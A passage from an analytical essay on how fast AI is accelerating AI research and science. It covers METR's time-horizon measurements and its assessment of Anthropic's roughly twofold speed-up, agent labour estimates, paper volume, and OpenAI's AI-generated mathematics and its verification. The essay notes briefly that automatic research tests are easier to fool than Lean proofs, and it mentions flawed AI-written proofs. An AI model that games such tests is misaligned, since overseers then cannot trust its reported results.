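Politics could also determine when AGI arrives. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given time. Such a limit would lengthen the pre-AGI period but could also restrict the automated research that the claim depends on.

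### How much research remains

If AGI requires a fixed amount of research, the claim is true for AI research if the work remaining in the early 2020s was larger than everything the field had done before then, and false otherwise. The speed at which AI systems do the remaining work doesn't affect the result.

Estimates of how much research it takes to reach superintelligence differ enormously. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned why it takes so much labour in *AI 2027*, where the AI workforce does about 1.6 million person-years of research in October 2027 alone (see the calculation in the last section). Byrnes doubts that language models can ever become superintelligent. He expects a new kind of AI to replace them, and thinks it will take only dozens or hundreds of person-years of research to get from its first important uses to full superintelligence.

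He argues that general ability doesn't need separate research for each subject. Language models can answer textbook questions about injection-moulding machinery, even though none of their designers worked on that topic. Similarly, the human brain evolved for life on the savannah, yet people can run factories. If a new kind of AI learned as well as people do, its developers might have little left to add.

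An *AI 2027* co-author replied that leading AI systems already take hundreds or perhaps low thousands of person-years of relevant work each year, and that the gap Byrnes describes is probably larger than one year's progress. After allowing for diminishing returns, limited compute and the inefficiency of working in parallel, he estimated that closing the gap would take at least thousands of person-years, and probably far more. He considered Byrnes's scenario to be among roughly the fastest 5 per cent of possibilities.

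The labour would go into planning and interpreting experiments, and into theoretical ideas that mostly lead nowhere. Another participant suggested that this is why the estimates differ. Today's AI research depends on trial and error, which could take millions of researcher-years if AI systems simply did more of it. A better understanding of intelligence might need far less work.

The reply to Byrnes has more evidence behind it, since AI research so far has taken a lot of labour and many experiments. But it extrapolates from language models, and Byrnes argues that the next kind of AI will be different. His estimate has no comparable track record. Both describe the distance to superintelligence, so the distance to AGI should be shorter.

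For AI research as a whole, the assumed total before 2023 was 2 million researcher-years. A few thousand more would be far less than that, and the *AI 2027* workforce could do them in a couple of hours, ignoring any loss of efficiency from working in parallel. But Byrnes counts only the work done after the new kind of AI becomes useful. Finding it could take many years, and language models might do a great deal of research in other fields during that time. He expects them to help with the search only as earlier research tools did. His view therefore allows for a very large amount of research before AGI, followed by a very short final step.

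### How much time there is

Recent forecasts put heavy automation of AI research a few years away. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also brought forward by about a year and a half their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They cited faster growth in time horizons and the rapid adoption of coding agents, and judged that events were unfolding at about 65 per cent of the speed described in *AI 2027*.

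In September 2026, Chan and colleagues reported that, according to some tentative extrapolations, by mid-2028 AI will complete AI R&D projects that take people months. They say full automation within the next few years deserves serious attention. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Jack Clark said in May 2026 there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

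Forecasts about the acceleration itself have been more cautious. In a small METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. Those answers predate much of the progress in coding agents, so they probably understate current opinion. But automation may not produce such a tripling, and experience with automated coding has not yet shown whether it will.

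These forecasts mostly date the automation of AI research, but the claim depends on how long AGI takes after that. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the tenfold pace comes 17 months after AI systems take over all AI R&D. That would be around the end of 2029 if they took over by mid-2028, or around the end of 2031 if they took over by mid-2030. Those 17 months contain 3.4 years of progress at today's pace, so AGI would arrive before the tenfold pace if it needed less progress than that.

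AGI would probably arrive before the acceleration had compounded for long. AI systems that can do every job in AI research, including choosing what to study and managing large projects, already have most of the abilities that AGI requires. In that case, the fastest growth would come after AGI. For the acceleration to compound for long before AGI, something would have to delay AGI while research continued. The most likely causes are a shortage of chips, slow progress on skills that are hard to test, or a decision to wait.

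## How much AI speeds up AI research today

The most direct estimate comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November 2026 it concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company. Most other measurements cover things that are easier to observe, such as the length of tasks AI systems can complete or the share of a company's code they write. Many of these make the speed-up look larger than it probably is.

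### Time horizons

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks as quickly as they can. The average time of the people who succeed becomes the length of the task. METR then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

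*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

*P* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. *h* is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon and *β* is 1. It succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours and 80 per cent of the time on three-hour tasks, but it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about seven minutes. An agent can therefore have a long horizon and still need a lot of checking.

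A horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent takes to do it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

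The table gives estimates that METR (2026) published in January. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent values by up to about a fifth.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
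| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

The warning reflects a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. Once an agent completes most of the long tasks, too few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. The estimate of that length then depends on how the curve is extended past the data.

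The choice of tasks affects the results even for shorter horizons. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, though neither model had changed. The larger collection also reduced the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Horizons clearly grew very fast until early 2026, but these measurements don't show whether growth has sped up since.

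METR's results are also a better guide to engineering than to research. Its tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the result. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire and perhaps much less for someone who knows the code. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

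Tests built around AI research show the same rapid improvement. Clark's *Automating AI Research* describes a task in which Anthropic's models have to speed up the code for training a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

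AI did less well on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to train a small existing model to score higher on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. In April 2026, models trained by the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent. Versions of the same models trained by researchers at the companies that made them scored 51 per cent. Both tasks give an agent a number to improve, which many research questions don't.

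### How much of the work AI does

AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. Each engineer was also producing about eight times as much code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint, and that Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

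Code is only one part of research, so in September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

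Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at AL4 on 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent may overstate how much the models improved. If most work was already just below AL4, a modest improvement could have raised a quarter of it to that level. Anthropic also bases the index on Slack messages and other internal documents and has its own models rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A consistent bias in the ratings would distort the level more than the trend, but a new model might rate the same work differently, which would distort the trend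 too.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Most of the labour may still be saved if a person has to step in once during an eight-hour task, but much less is saved if the person has to notice that the whole approach is wrong.

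The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he argues that OpenAI's own chart shows its models' performance on real research tasks staying flat, even though the models kept improving on public benchmarks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and newer models might do better. Still, the agents failed to produce work that an expert in the subject would accept, which METR's tasks mostly don't test.

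Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving too. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps its models chose in research sessions with those a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is much easier than choosing a good project, since a bad step usually wastes hours and a bad project can waste months.

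### Why more AI work doesn't mean equally faster research

An AI system can write all of a programmer's code and still slow the programmer down, if explaining the task and fixing the result take longer than writing the code by hand. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on.

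The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

The trial used models from early 2025 and people who already knew their code very well, so it is a poor guide to what AI does for researchers now. The gap between what participants believed about AI's effect on their speed and what the trial measured remains more relevant, because much of the evidence about AI companies comes from asking their staff.

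By February 2026 METR had data from a follow-up. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For new participants, the estimate was 4 per cent less time.

Both estimates are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it, so this kind of experiment may not be possible for much longer.

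Larger studies of software show that AI can increase coding activity much more than it increases finished software or its use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). More code doesn't help much if people still take as long to decide what to build, test it and persuade anyone to use it.

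Kwa makes a similar argument about the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic, though he notes that others at METR disagree with him. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code, because the other work would then fill all their time. An eightfold rise means they are also writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as tests of less promising ideas. That code is probably worth less than the code they would have written anyway.

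If coding and other work can partly replace each other, the gain is larger but still well below eightfold. In the middle case from earlier, where the elasticity of substitution is 1, engineers keep spending half their time on each. Eight times the code then produces √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If coding was only a quarter of the work, it produces 1.7 times the output.

Staff surveys need at least as large a discount. In March 2026 the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. By October staff using the most capable internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers, which came from informal polls on Slack, as very weak evidence. METR (2026) also found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic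 risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Even if an answer of 12 is accurate, the company's research as a whole could speed up by much less. Suppose AI does half the work 12 times as fast, while the other half, which consists of waiting for training runs, sharing out compute and checking results, takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole would go 1.85 times as fast.

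### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

Anthropic has for some time reported on whether AI has made its progress twice as fast. In August 2026 its public risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration. The same card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself.)

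The company was less sure in the unpublished version of the August report. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this version gave a central estimate of the acceleration just below two, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

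METR published its own estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers had worked with Anthropic's internal data. They saw test scores for unreleased models and information on training and compute, and they interviewed staff.

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of the company's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After also allowing for doubts about the index, METR judges that progress is roughly twice as fast, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

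If four-fifths of a 90 per cent increase came from AI, then AI sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier pace. But the index rises both because Anthropic trains its models with more compute and because it improves its methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so the methods must have sped up by more than the index did. If growing compute accounted for, say, half of the earlier progress, methods would now be improving 2.8 times as fast as before. AI's effect on research could therefore be larger than the headline figure.

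#### How far to trust the estimate

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI companies have become very good at training models on such tasks. Progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

The rate of progress can nearly double with little help from AI. Growth in Epoch AI's index rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in 2024, when coding tools were still too weak to explain the change. Companies were starting to spend heavily on training models to reason through problems with checkable answers, and a new method can bring large gains while spending on it is still low. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024 and already includes most of that jump, so the jump can't explain METR's result. But a similar change in methods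 could explain part of the recent acceleration, and the 80 per cent attribution is the least certain number in the assessment.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it added new models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz says one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Outsiders like Naam, who can look only at released models, may therefore see little acceleration even if METR is right.

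Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and promised a report with the company's own analysis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full reply.

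METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may appeal to investors. But Anthropic's own public report had made the acceleration look smaller than METR thought it was, which counts against the idea that the company was trying to exaggerate.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team did not fully agree. Even so, the result surprised several close observers. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

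The true speedup seems most likely to be between 1.3 and 2 times, with a fair chance that it is higher. That is much more than the developer trials suggest and much less than Anthropic employees report. This estimate is for Anthropic in October 2026, and no comparable outside estimate exists for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

#### What it means for the feedback loop

According to METR, Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, though there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. METR's finding therefore doesn't show that AI can run the loop by itself, but it suggests a need to update Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the loop's strength, which relied on staff reports from earlier in 2026. Chan and colleagues had already written in September that gains from newer systems were probably approaching the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

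METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This is only weak evidence in the dispute over whether a shortage of compute would hold back a much larger AI workforce. METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic's compute was also still growing, so its experience can't show what would happen if compute stayed fixed.

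In a review published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

### How much labour the agents supply

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint. If they ran day and night, they would work 263 million hours a year. If each of those hours replaced an hour of a person's work, the agents would do 131,000 researcher-years of work each year.

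An agent's hour is probably worth much less than that on average. Anthropic analysed just over a billion decisions that its agents made in August. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, which is slow for software that can write a command in moments. The agents probably spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. Some of their work fails, repeats another agent's work, or goes into products instead of research.

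The table shows the labour under three assumptions. The last column assumes that Anthropic has 3,000 research staff, in line with the earlier estimate for leading companies.

| Human hours that one agent-hour replaces | Researcher-years per year | Compared with 3,000 human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131,000 | 44 times |
| 0.1 | 13,000 | 4 times |
| 0.01 | 1,300 | Less than half |

The top row is hard to believe. If AI supplied 44 times as much labour as the staff, the speed of research would probably have more than doubled, even with a heavy penalty for working in parallel. When the penalty *λ* is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, so AI would be adding 9,000 researcher-years a year to the staff's 3,000. With no penalty, it would be adding 3,000. Both figures lie between the lower two rows, so 1,300 to 13,000 is a reasonable range. It is a rough guess, because nobody has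 measured how much human research time an hour of an agent's work replaces.

In that range, Anthropic's agents would take between about six months and just over five years to match the 7,000 researcher-years assumed earlier for all research at the leading AI companies before 2023. The narrowest version of the claim may therefore come true soon, at least when research is measured by input. At a constant rate, the agents would take at least 150 years to match the 2 million researcher-years for AI research as a whole, and more than 20,000 years to match all human research.

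Other companies run agents too, and the number of agents is growing quickly. Six companies at the top of the range would supply about 79,000 researcher-years a year, the lower starting point in the earlier table of growth rates. From there, if AI labour grew 25-fold a year, it would match all earlier human research in three and a half years. If it grew fivefold a year, that would take about six years.

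## What AI has done to the volume and quality of scientific work

If AI agents already do thousands of researcher-years of work a year, that work should produce some extra science. In most fields the growth so far is modest. Scientists who write with language models seem to publish between a third and three-fifths more papers, far less than the 25-fold yearly rise in research labour. Mathematics is the exception. AI has produced hundreds of new mathematical results within a few months, faster than people can read them.

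### More papers from each scientist

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studIed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

To identify AI users, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its word choices with the originals. They used the differences to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They counted an author as an AI user from the first flagged paper onwards, then compared each user's change in output with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

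AI users' output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN. The gains ranged from 24 per cent for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89 per cent for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This suggests that AI mostly saved people time on writing in English, which is a small part of research.

The study can't prove that AI caused the rise. Someone in a productive year writes more abstracts, so the program has more chances to flag one. The program also misses people who heavily edit what a model writes. The data end before reasoning models and research agents came into use, so the effect could be much larger now.

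Even a large gain in papers per author would raise total output only as much as a few years of ordinary growth. If a third of scientists used AI and each wrote half as many papers again, scientists would publish about 17 per cent more papers. At the long-run growth rate of about 5 per cent a year, the same increase takes about three years.

The effect on quality is harder to measure. Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same pattern.

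This means that polished writing is no longer a sign of careful work, so referees can't use it to judge papers quickly, just when they have more to read. It doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

Submissions to machine-learning conferences have grown faster than the literature as a whole. ICLR submissions rose from those 7,243 papers to more than 19,000 for its 2026 meeting, and NeurIPS submissions rose from 15,671 in 2024 to 21,575 in 2025. Writing tools explain only part of the growth, since many more people now work on AI.

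Conference organisers have responded more with rules about AI use than with limits on volume. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for any errors. In late 2025, arXiv's computer science section began accepting review articles and position papers only if they had already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write. Ordinary research papers, which make up most of the volume, were exempt.

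### Work produced mainly by AI

The Japanese company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist, the automated pipeline whose paper passed peer review. The company submitted three of the pipeline's papers to a workshop at ICLR in 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, so one success in three is a weak result. Chan and colleagues call it "an early proof of concept".

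The mathematics OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 is far more impressive. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave a model about 4,000 problems. It published 722 manuscripts in 372 families, and each family groups a main result with its consequences or alternative proofs. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of ChatGPT.

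If each of the 4,000 attempts had taken three hours, the total would have been 12,000 hours, or about 17 per manuscript. The true figure may be higher, because some of the most important results did not follow the standard procedure. Outsiders can't check any of this yet. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model themselves (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

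#### What experts have confirmed and rejected

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release, which is a lower limit on the error rate because experts have not yet read most of the manuscripts closely.

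A computer has checked proofs of about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's release of 700 AI mathematics manuscripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That is roughly 300 results, if each manuscript has one main result. Sutherland expects most of the release to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the proofs that no computer has checked.

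Some of the work is excellent. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, counts "dozens" of remarkable results, according to *De la pure folie* (2026). Other manuscripts are nearly useless in their present form. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems but could not understand it. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that some of the results were not new.

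Experts have especially closely examined one claimed result from OpenAI's model, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's important zeros, the inputs where it equals zero, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model's claimed result is that none has a real part above 7/8. A second manuscript gave a proof with 11/12 in place of 7/8.

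Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques the work builds on, said in October he believed the 11/12 proof was correct. No journal is known to have finished reviewing either manuscript by the end of October (kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*). Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). In the same article, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

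Six weeks after OpenAI's release, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. The new theorem implies both earlier ones, because if every important zero has a real part of 1/2, none has a real part above 7/8 or 11/12.

Something similar happened with the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. The October release claimed a proof in four dimensions, and 20 days later OpenAI announced one for any number of dimensions. When new results supersede earlier ones this quickly, a count of theorems overstates how much mathematics has advanced, though the earlier proofs may still contain useful methods.

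### The refereeing arithmetic

ICLR 2024 collected about 28,000 referee reports, nearly four for each paper. If each report took five hours, which is a guess, the reports took 140,000 hours in total, or 70 researcher-years. If each referee wrote three reports, the conference needed about 9,300 referees.

Ten times as many papers would require 93,000 referees, almost a third of the 300,000 AI researchers assumed earlier for 2023, and this is only one of several large conferences. The field is growing, but more slowly than such an increase in papers would require.

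The next table extends the calculation to science in general. The calculation is based on assumed values for the hours per paper, a working year of 2,000 hours, and one new paper per researcher each year.

| Type of check | Hours per paper | Share of researchers' time now | With 10 times the papers | With 100 times the papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refereeing (four reports) | 20 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
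| Checking a long proof line by line | 100 | 5% | 50% | 500% |
| Repeating the experiments | 1,000 | 50% | 500% | 5,000% |

Researchers could probably cope with ten times as much ordinary refereeing, though they would hate it. A hundredfold rise would take up all their working time. If the number of papers grew 25-fold a year, as the amount of AI labour might, it would rise a hundredfold in about 17 months.

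Ordinary refereeing is also the weakest check in the table. Referees mostly judge whether a paper is plausible and interesting, and they rarely repeat the work. This has been good enough partly because writing a convincing paper used to take months. When it takes a few hours of computing, referees need stricter checks, which are the hardest for people to scale up.

OpenAI's release already shows the imbalance. About 420 of its manuscripts seem to have no machine-checked proof. If each took a researcher 100 hours to check, checking them all would take about 21 researcher-years. That is three and a half times as many hours as the model may have spent on all 4,000 problems.

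AI could do some of the refereeing. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest "reviewer agents" that look for flawed methods and verify claims. But when Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, the response described it as "a serious hallucination". An editor who received such a review would need an expert to tell whether the mistake was in the manuscript or in the review.

### Where machines can do the checking

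When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line a second, a person would need about 4,700 hours, or more than two researcher-years, just to get through it. Volunteers certified it in a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes:

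- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
- Dozens of people ran Alpöge's code and got the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, including Lean's own kernel, accepted the proof.

People had to understand only the statement, which is short. This removes the bottleneck, because the human work doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

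The hypothesis is so famous that someone had formalised it long before, which helped. For a new result, an expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the author's claim. A correct proof can still prove the wrong theorem, for instance because a definition leaves out an important case. Checking the statement takes much less time than reading a long proof, but someone has to do it for every new result.

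The written proof can also differ from the one the computer checked. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the formal version, written in Lean, doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. So people who study the paper are reading an argument that no computer has checked.

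A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with Lean proofs, and said there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, accused the company of using their data and ideas for its Navier–Stokes solution. OpenAI denies this.

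A proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). At ten pages every working day, a mathematician would need a century to read them.

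#### Tests outside mathematics

AI research has automatic tests too, such as timing a training script, but they are easier to fool than Lean and can't show whether an improvement will still work at a much larger scale. Automatic tests therefore remove most of the checking people must do for well-defined engineering tasks, but much less of it for new ideas. Alignment research has even fewer such tests.

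In experimental science, testing an idea requires a laboratory. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic laboratory, which used AI to plan and interpret experiments, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray measurements and argued that the laboratory had made no new materials. They thought many of the products were known compounds whose atoms were less neatly ordered than the predictions assumed.

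The robots had made and measured real samples quickly. The weak step was interpretation, where software matched the measurements to the compounds it expected to find. Specialists had to recheck the data by hand, which took far longer than 17 days.

More robots would produce more samples but wouldn't speed up this expert review, though better software might. Someone would still have to make the compound again to be sure of a surprising result or, in medicine, run another trial.

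### What to count

The number of papers is the worst basis for claiming that AI-accelerated research could exceed all earlier research. All earlier publications amount to about 20 years of output at the present pace, so scientists would match the entire literature if they published four times as much for five years. AI could make this happen without adding much knowledge. If each manuscript took 17 hours of computing, 1,900 copies of a model like OpenAI's running continuously could write a million in a year, provided people could find enough problems for them to work on.

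Verified results are a much better basis, but a computer can prove endless true statements that nobody cares about, such as the sums of particular pairs of large numbers. The simplest remedy is to count only verified answers to questions that people had already asked. That also makes failures visible, since everyone can see which questions remain open.

OpenAI's release only partly meets this standard. The company published results for about 9 per cent of the problems it tried, but not the problems its model failed to solve, which Sutherland thinks it should also publish. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the more specialised questions, and suspect that the model came up with them itself.

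AI's progress in mathematics looks greater if harder problems count for more. Three hundred machine-checked results are a tiny fraction of what mathematicians publish in a year. But in under three months, AI appears to have helped settle two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. People had solved only one of these famous open questions between the list's publication in 2000 and September 2026. Whose ideas the AI used for Navier–Stokes is still disputed.

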